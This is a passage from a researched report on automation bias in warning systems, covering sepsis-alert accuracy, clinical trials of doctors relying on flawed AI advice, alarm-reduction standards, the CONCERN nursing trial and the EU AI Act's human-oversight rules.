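| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | about 21% | 82% | 11% |

The second version is better than the first, which had a predictive value of 7% to 14% at the same hit rate in the four health systems. But most of the second version's alerts are still false.

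Accuracy also varies a lot from place to place. To catch 60% of cases, the researchers had to set the threshold at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a doctor who moves between them can't assume that a score of 30 means the same thing in both. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues tested the model on pairs of patients in which only one was about to develop sepsis. It picked the right one 90% of the time in the emergency department, 82% on the wards and 76% in intensive care.

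Updates create a similar problem over time. When the four health systems replaced the first version with the second, they changed nothing else about how staff received alerts. A nurse who had learned that about one in ten of the old alerts was true may have kept distrusting the new ones, which were about twice as likely to be true. If an update made a model worse, the same habit would leave staff trusting it too much. The researchers did not measure how staff responded to the change.

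Per-patient figures understate how many false alarms staff would see, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour. Hospitals can reduce the interruptions by muting a patient's alerts for a few hours after the first. But when the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the model became little better than chance, probably because an early false alert often silenced a later true one.

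Staff can also misread the absence of an alert early in a patient's stay. The model's second version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count result is available, so without that result, the absence of an alert is not evidence that the patient is well. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis before the model could assess them.

Better predictions help only if they change what doctors do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies had measured results in real care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two randomised trials. In an American trial with 598 emergency patients, a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also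 spent a median of 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. In a Thai trial, alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The American trial tested the flag and the message together, so much of the improvement may have come from involving the pharmacist.

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared another system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026). The main evidence that it saves lives is a study without random assignment, which found fewer deaths when staff confirmed an alert promptly. Staff may confirm alerts faster when a case is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival.

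### Alerts that repeat what the doctor already suspects

Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may rise and set off an alert. The doctor could take the alert as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI made the same kind of mistake.

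Researchers can test for this by counting only the scores that came before doctors showed any sign of suspicion. When Wong, Currey and colleagues did this at the four health systems, the second version's accuracy on the measure that uses pairs of patients fell by only one to three percentage points. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores after doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference. But excluding scores after they ordered a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how severe an infection is, reduced accuracy from 89% to 75%. Other measures improved at the same time, so the mix of patients had probably changed too.

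These studies create another overlap by counting a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, they can help it count as a true alarm. A case that the model doesn't flag and doctors don't notice isn't counted as a miss. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that alerts didn't add many recorded cases, but this doesn't show how many cases both the model and the doctors missed.

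### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a paragraph of medical reasoning, whereas a smoke detector only sounds an alarm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors.

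About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. Doctors with error-free advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how flawed advice compares with no advice. It also can't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had received it.

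*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether references help doctors check an AI model's answers. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

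When the AI was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought at least one source did kept it in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues conclude that doctors can be less likely to resist wrong advice when sources appear to support it. But the doctors may sometimes have judged the sources more favourably because the AI's answer had already persuaded them.

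The doctors could still have done better by trusting the AI more. In 219 decisions, only one of the two, the doctor or the AI, was right, and in 171 of those it was the AI. A doctor who always accepted the AI's answer would have been right on about 87.5% of all questions, compared with the 82.6% the doctors achieved. Even when the doctors found no support in the sources, the AI was right in 50 of the 75 decisions where only one of the two was right.

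Although the doctors relied too little on the AI overall, they treated its sources as much stronger evidence than they were. In these disagreements, they thought the sources supported 71% of the AI's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Yet they gave up their own answer in 75% of cases where they saw support and 25% of cases where they didn't. On a real ward, they would also have had the patient in front of them, which could make their own judgement more reliable.

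Results from other trials are also mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In another trial, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

### Summaries that leave out the danger

When organisations use AI to sort and summarise messages, a model may discard a report before anyone can decide whether to believe it. An officer might never see a lookout's report, for example. The Israeli general who criticised the army's use of speech-to-text software had a similar worry.

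Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow request makes models leave out dangers they can otherwise identify. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When asked to report all important findings, four language models mentioned the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the model.

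When told to report only the nodule and nothing else, none of the models ever mentioned the danger. That result is less worrying than a model leaving out a collapsed lung when a doctor simply asks for a work-up of a nodule, because here the models were following an explicit instruction.

People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. But a radiologist who misses something on one scan may catch it on the next, while a model given the same narrow instruction for every scan could repeat the omission thousands of times.

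The rates may not apply to current systems. OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the worst performers, in 2024, and one leading model in the wider study reported the dangers reliably even when given a narrow task. The scenarios were also artificial and contained medical findings rather than conflicting reports from people. In a smaller test, a separate check with an open-ended instruction recovered every finding that the models had omitted. This is encouraging, but the test's 24 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

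At the guard post, a narrow instruction to the model could do the most harm when the officer most needs the lookout. Suppose the model is told to summarise the night's messages, covering sensor alarms and anything related to them, and it passes on the lookout's reports of movement only when the sensor has also sounded. If attackers have disabled the sensor so that it detects only 10% of their attacks, the lookout still reports 60% of attacks, but the model passes on the lookout's reports for only 6% of attacks. The officer would see a quiet sensor and a summary with no reports of movement, and might take them for two independent signs of safety.

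### Intelligence, missile warning and weather

Intelligence agencies already use AI in routine work. In June 2025 Frank Whitworth, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said the agency was distributing some reports that AI had produced with "no human hands" involved. That year NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines military data and helps staff find targets. Neither the agency nor NATO has published how often analysts overrule these systems or how often the analysts are right to do so. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether AI makes analysts more likely to neglect other evidence.

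Public statements about AI in nuclear missile warning mostly concern plans. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI would help people make decisions faster and that humans would keep authority over nuclear weapons. A US law passed in December 2024 states that AI should not undermine the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

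These assurances cover the launch decision but not necessarily the evidence behind it. In 1979, officers identified a false alarm by checking sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computer. If an AI model filtered all the data first, a person could still have full authority over a launch but no independent data to check the warning against.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model as a regular service in February 2025, alongside an older model that solves physical equations. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own AI models that December. The AI models need far less computing power than the older ones and are more accurate on many measures.

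Extreme events are harder for an AI model to forecast because it has few examples to learn from. In a study published in 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training data, then tested it on conditions that had led to such storms. The model consistently forecast weaker storms, so a warning service that relied on it alone would have understated the danger of the strongest ones. It did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean.

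Forecasters can compare an AI forecast with one from a physical model, which is a useful check because the two methods work differently. But the European centre starts both from the same estimate of the current weather. If that estimate misses a developing storm, the two forecasts may agree and both be wrong.

### Fewer false alarms and more notice of nurses' worries

AI can reduce false alarms by using evidence that simpler systems leave out. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER. When a patient's risk score fell in an uncertain range, the language model searched the clinical notes for symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. In a test on 754 emergency visits at two hospitals, the hit rate stayed at 70.8% while false alarms fell by about three-quarters,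 which raised the share of alarms that were correct from 25% to 58%.

That 58% is not directly comparable with the figures for Epic's model, because 18% of the patients in this test had sepsis. In a hospital where 4% of patients had sepsis, the combined system's predictive value would be about 20% if its hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same. The fall in false alarms would still matter to staff, since the original model's predictive value would be only about 6%. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of these patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so many of the remaining false alarms may have been useful.

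There is some evidence that AI detects signs of trouble before people do. When Epic's second model correctly predicted sepsis, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting it, depending on which of the four health systems the patient was in.

Earlier alerts may also save lives. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) describes 11 hospitals that began automatically alerting emergency response teams to deteriorating patients. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. But these figures compare periods before and after the change, and the hospitals also trained staff and changed how the teams worked.

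The best evidence that AI can draw attention to neglected human reports comes from a system called CONCERN. Nurses often record their worries in comments on a patient's chart, but other staff rarely view them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. CONCERN searches the records for signs that a nurse is worried and shows the whole team a risk score. In a randomised trial of about 60,000 admissions, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 0.55% of patients died in hospital units that used the system, compared with 0.95% in units that did not, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

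The trial compared the whole system with ordinary care, so it can't show whether patients did better because doctors took nurses' worries more seriously or because any alert would have brought more attention. But it shows that a warning system can draw on human judgement instead of competing with it. A score based on the nurse's notes could have given the doctor in the opening example, who saw normal readings and stayed away, a reason to come.

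The score can still mislead a doctor who forgets where it comes from. If a nurse phones about a patient and the score is also high, both may reflect the same nurse's worry, so the doctor should not count them as two independent warnings. Some worries never reach the records. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (2026) describes Martha's Rule, which lets families in the United Kingdom request an urgent review. It followed the death of a 13-year-old girl from sepsis, after staff had not acted on her family's concerns. A model that reads charts can't detect what a parent has noticed unless somebody writes it down. On a busy night, nurses may also have less time to write notes, so the score could stay low even when they are worried.

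## Designs, training and rules that aim to keep people checking

A hospital that wants its staff to check more carefully could cut the number of alarms, ask doctors to record an opinion before they open the monitor's record, teach everyone about automation bias, or display nurses' concerns on the same screen as the patient's pulse. These measures address different failures, and a measure that reduces one can increase another. With fewer false alarms, for example, nurses will probably respond to the remaining alarms more quickly, but they may also feel safer when the monitor is silent.

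### Fewer alarms

The most direct remedy for alert fatigue is to remove alarms that don't require anyone to act. In 2014 Deborah Whalen and colleagues described how a heart ward at Boston Medical Center widened some of its alarm limits and stopped using alarms that cancelled themselves. The number of audible alarms fell by 89%.

Briefly delaying alarms also helps, because many last only seconds. In a study published in 2009, Matthias Görges and colleagues observed alarms in an intensive-care unit and calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the alarms that staff ignored or that achieved nothing, and a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds. Real alarms would be delayed too. That hardly matters if a patient's oxygen is falling slowly, but it matters a lot if the heart has stopped, so the delay has to depend on the type of alarm.

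Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it causes more misses. Training staff to cope with a badly designed system is a poor substitute for these changes. Xie and colleagues found that nurses' digital skills could not make up for hard-to-use software or a shortage of staff.

The best-known formal standards for alarms in oil refineries and power stations are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. Engineers review each alarm and record its cause, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. If there is nothing to do, the signal shouldn't be an alarm. Under both standards, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal running. Under ISA-18.2, the most an operator can manage is about two every ten minutes, and the target is no more than ten in any ten-minute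 period, even when something has gone wrong.

Operators at the Milford Haven refinery received alarms at about 25 times that upper limit. The San Francisco intensive-care units had 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients there would have heard about 16 an hour, more than the 12 that ISA-18.2 allows for a plant operator.

A target alarm rate limits how many alarms people have to read, but it doesn't show whether the alarms are true. A manager could meet the target by switching off alarms that people need, so the written review of each alarm is probably more useful.

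### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A graded alarm shows whether a reading barely passed the threshold or passed it by a wide margin, which an alarm that only sounds or stays silent cannot do. Suppose the guard post's sensor gives a red alarm when the evidence passes a strict threshold, with an 80% hit rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate, and an amber alarm when the evidence passes only the original threshold. Over 100,000 watch periods, the sensor would give about 580 red alarms, 80 of them real, and about 1,510 amber alarms, 15 of them real.

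The officer could send a patrol to every red alarm, and to an amber alarm only if the lookout also reports movement. If the sensor and the lookout are independent, the officer would send about 680 patrols, which would meet 89 of the 100 attacks. If the officer answered every alarm, almost 2,100 patrols would meet 95.

In a 2014 experiment, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while participants also did another task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. When participants could check alarms against the raw data, checking worsened performance on the other task for people with ordinary alarms, but not for those with graded alarms.

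However, the grades have to be accurate. Colour bands copied from another hospital could mislead staff, as Epic's sepsis scores show. Some people will also take amber to mean they don't need to act.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

A doctor who opens the monitor's record first may never form a separate opinion of the patient. Asking the doctor to write down a provisional judgement beforehand is meant to prevent this. It also lets the hospital work out later how often the doctor was right and how much the monitor changed the doctor's mind.

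In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs meant to keep people checking an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away. But they liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

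Deciding before seeing an AI's answer can also make people less willing to change their minds. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Deciding first would probably have made things worse for the radiologists who gave an AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. It seems better suited to people who tend to accept whatever the AI shows them.

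It also does not prevent omission errors on a ward, because if no alarm sounds and nobody goes to the bed, nobody is asked for an opinion.

### A second reader

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The second reader is most useful if they don't know what the first one decided. If each misses 20% of cancers independently, together they miss 4%, but a second reader who always agrees with the first adds nothing. Two people who share a job may also each do less of it. Skitka cites an experiment in which people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who did it alone.

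Having a second radiologist read every mammogram takes time. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women used an AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, so a radiologist still looked at every image. Screening with the AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading, and required 44% fewer readings.

### Separate jobs for people and AI

Some researchers would go further and stop asking doctors to weigh an AI's opinion against their own. In a 2025 editorial, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol proposed giving AI and radiologists different jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar's complaint that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". The editorial describes three arrangements:

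- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their experiment with chest X-rays. They argue that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to a radiologist using the AI.

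The Swedish trial is partial evidence for dividing up cases. The jobs were not fully separate, because the radiologists could also see the AI's marks on images the AI rated as high risk. Rajpurkar and Topol say hospitals still need to test their proposal in pilot programmes.

Giving AI and radiologists separate jobs removes some opportunities for automation bias and creates others. If the AI prepares the patient's history, it can leave out important information. If it clears normal images by itself, it becomes hospital policy to rely on the AI when it flags nothing. This could be a good policy, provided the hospital knows how often the AI is wrong. Radiologists could find out by reading a random sample of the images it cleared. If 1 in 1,000 of those images was wrongly cleared, they would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

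### Telling people to check

The simplest countermeasure is an instruction. Skitka tested several instructions in one experiment with 144 students, who did the same simulated flying task as in the experiment on unannounced events. Forty-eight worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped to watch for events while doing a list of multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

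Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every directive from the aid. Skitka also divided the crews into three groups by training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and the second learned that they had to. The third group got the same instruction as the second, but also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. As before, the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events.

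| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told they must check, and taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference to either kind of error, and the order to check had no significant effect by itself. People who were taught about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong directives, but still followed more than two out of six. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

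The lesson about bias may deserve less credit than this suggests, because the group that received it was also ordered to check. The lesson itself accounts only for the difference between 3.31 and 2.59. Skitka reports this difference as significant, but the scores varied so much that, with about 32 crews in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Chance would be much less likely to produce the fall from 3.84 to 2.59. The order alone might also have a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

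The lesson about bias didn't reduce omission errors, probably because avoiding them means scanning the gauges constantly, and the lesson didn't give anyone more time to do that. The second crew member could have helped scan, but was busy with multiplication and may have assumed that the pilot or the aid was watching.

All of the students flew soon after their training. Training that works for an hour may wear off after a year of nights when the monitor is right.

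### Letting trainees see the system fail

People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from being told that it can. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who supervised a simulated process with an automated aid. During practice, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later ones more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything they should have. The experiment was too small to establish whether the training stopped people from following wrong advice. The later, larger space-capsule experiment suggests that seeing a failure does help, since students who had seen an early one were much less likely to accept the later wrong diagnosis.

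This training requires a simulator that can produce realistic failures, and trainers have to decide how many to include. A nurse who sees a monitor fail five times in an afternoon of training may start to distrust a device that fails once in 1,000 nights. Telling trainees the true failure rate afterwards might correct this, though they may remember the failures better than the rate.

### Explanations

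Designers often hope that explanations will help people spot an AI's mistakes. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested an unusual explanation, a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and which features contributed to the bias. Forty-eight members of the American public made parole decisions about profiles the researchers had built from real court data. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart.

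The simulated recommendations were right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about 50% of them. Participants agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.305). The chart may still have had an effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6.6 percentage points, which would remove most of the AI's influence, to a rise of about two points.

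Participants found the system harder to use with the charts. Its average usability score fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100, and accuracy stayed at about 60%.

Daish and colleagues also report that the charts made decisions fairer. For example, the average gap between a participant's accuracy on men and on women was 24 points when participants worked alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. But gaps like these shrink as people make more decisions, because chance has less influence. A person with no bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points over eight, 16 and 32 decisions. The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand showed this wasn't a problem, but the number of decisions could account for the whole improvement.

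The charts described the AI's general bias, so they did little to help participants judge a particular recommendation. Explanations of individual recommendations have a mixed record too. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which Daish and colleagues summarise, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but did not make them more accurate.

Explanations seem to reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in a 2023 study in which an AI suggested exits to mazes, and people could trace the route themselves or trust the AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A sepsis alert that links to the three readings behind it could help a doctor in the same way. A paragraph of fluent medical reasoning might not, since checking it can take as long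 as examining the patient.

### Holding people responsible

People have more reason to look for mistakes when they expect to be held accountable for them. In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

*Check the box!* (2023) tested a weaker version of this idea in hiring. Participants chose job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some received only general information about it, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this might be because careful people do both.

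The two results are compatible if people check more when they expect to have to explain a decision to somebody. An on-screen sentence about responsibility doesn't create that expectation, but a weekly meeting where doctors discuss some of the alerts they accepted and some they overrode might create it.

Accountability can also make people rely more on the system. If a hospital investigates every nurse who ignored a true alarm, but nobody who obeyed a false one, nurses will learn that obeying is safer for them. To encourage checking, managers have to judge how people reached a decision, including when they followed the system and it turned out to be right.

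### Planted tests and practice without the system

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Airports test screeners with software that occasionally adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This makes threats seem more common and lets airports measure how many of the planted threats each screener catches. The same method could test whether people rely too much on a warning system when it gives no alert, if the system were set not to flag some of the planted threats.

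If a ward's monitor misses a patient's decline once in 1,000 nights, a nurse who works 200 nights a year would face a real miss about once every five years. Planting a test on one night in 50 would give the nurse about four tests a year. But a pale, confused patient is much harder to fake than a gun in a suitcase, so a hospital would probably have to use simulated records or actors.

Planted tests take up time, and people may mistake them for real events. NORAD's 1979 false alarm began with a test scenario in the live computer. Organisations therefore need a quick and reliable way to identify their own tests.

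Drills with the system switched off keep people's skills in use and show whether the organisation can function without it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

Drills should cover noticing problems as well as operating the controls. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for a 2014 study, most could still scan the instruments and fly by hand reasonably well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a border unit that switched off its sensors for a night would need somebody to play the attacker so that it could practise detecting intruders.

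### Channels for dissent and worry

None of these measures helps if a warning from a person never reaches anyone who can act on it. Some organisations appoint a person or unit to argue against the accepted view. Israel had such a unit before October 2023, and its head reached senior leaders but did not persuade them. The role itself may be part of the problem, because listeners know that the person's job is to disagree. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than someone playing devil's advocate. It might therefore help more to let the lookout or the sergeant speak directly to the people making the decision.

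Hospitals have tried letting worried nurses call an emergency team directly. An Australian trial called MERIT, published in 2005, introduced such teams at 12 of 23 hospitals. Staff could call a team if a patient's vital signs crossed a limit or simply because they were worried. Calls rose to nearly three times the rate at the other hospitals, but cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care did not fall significantly. Staff often didn't call, and only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care had received a visit from the team.

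One reason may be that a nurse who feels something is wrong can't always say what it is. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* describes specialist nurses who visit patients whom ward nurses are worried about, even if the patients' vital signs are normal, and help the ward nurses put the worry into words. It cites a review that lists what prompts such worry, including agitation, changes in breathing, an unexpected course of illness and simply being convinced that something is wrong. Most of the ward nurses who answered a questionnaire said they had learned from the visits and felt more confident, but this was a pilot at a single site.

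### Turning nurses' charting into a warning

The CONCERN system looks for signs in patient records that nurses are worried about a patient, without requiring them to call anyone. Worried nurses take measurements more often and at unusual times, and write more comments. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, nurses used to flag such patients by putting coloured paper at the front of the chart or circling readings in red, but electronic records have no equally visible equivalent. CONCERN uses the changes in nurses' behaviour to update a green, yellow or red icon every hour. Nurses, doctors and others treating the patient see the icon on their patient list and can click on it to see what the score is based on. The system adds little to alert fatigue because it doesn't sound an alarm or interrupt staff, but they do have to look at the list.

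The CONCERN trial randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the icon and 37 to carry on as usual (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025, with the same main findings (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

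| Outcome | Units with CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher |

Patients also went home sooner, after an average of 158 hours instead of 173. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The rise in transfers to intensive care fits the idea that staff acted earlier, since a timely transfer can prevent a death.

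But the way Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths makes the main result harder to interpret. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so the death count leaves out anyone who died after developing sepsis or moving to intensive care. The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected in the units with CONCERN, and roughly 100 more transfers to intensive care. Some patients who would have died on the ward may have died in intensive care instead, and so not been counted. Most intensive care patients survive, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but a count of all hospital deaths would be better evidence.

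Other warning systems have done less well. NEJM Clinician calls results mixed for systems based on vital signs and similar measurements. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* covered 571 patients at a St. Louis hospital. A computer sent alerts directly to an emergency team for some patients and hid them for others. Almost the same share of each group went to intensive care (17.8% and 18.2%). The trial was about a hundred times smaller than CONCERN's, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

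CONCERN depends on nurses' freedom to chart more when they are worried. If a hospital required hourly measurements for every patient, the extra measurements that now signal concern would be indistinguishable from routine ones. A hospital that cut its nursing staff because it had CONCERN would reduce the information the system relies on.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. High-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, hiring, education and medical devices, must allow effective human oversight. The company that develops a system must supply it in a way that lets overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output,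 and stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). They were postponed partly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late.

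The amendment also weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they should now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because the stricter duty was a burden, particularly on smaller firms.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that a duty of awareness will achieve much. The Act places this duty on the provider, but the organisation that uses the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload, tiredness and poor training. That organisation must assign competent overseers, but Article 14 doesn't make it responsible for their awareness of the bias. Providers may also decide that a notice in the manual is enough. Skitka's experiment supports this worry, since adding the word "Verify" to each directive had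 no significant effect. Even the lesson about bias, which is closer to what the Act seems to want, left omission errors unchanged.

Enforcement will be hard as well. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision can't prove automation bias, and that for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. They also warn that a provider that wants to look compliant could add so many doubts to the output that overseers start rejecting good advice. They argue that regulators should read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias, and that the coming technical standards should refer to current research on what works.

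Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is closer to independent double reading than to Skitka's two-person crews. However, two officers who compare the same photographs will both see the resemblance that led the software to select the suspect. The check would be much stronger if one of them had to look for other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time. Governments can exempt the police, border guards and immigration authorities from the rule if they consider it disproportionate, which could remove the protection where a mistake leads to an arrest.

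Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes researcher Ben Green's alternative, which would require an institution to justify its use of an AI system, evaluate it and submit it for democratic review. For example, a police force that wanted to use facial recognition could give its officers a set of matches that included known mistakes, and publish how many of the mistakes they caught.
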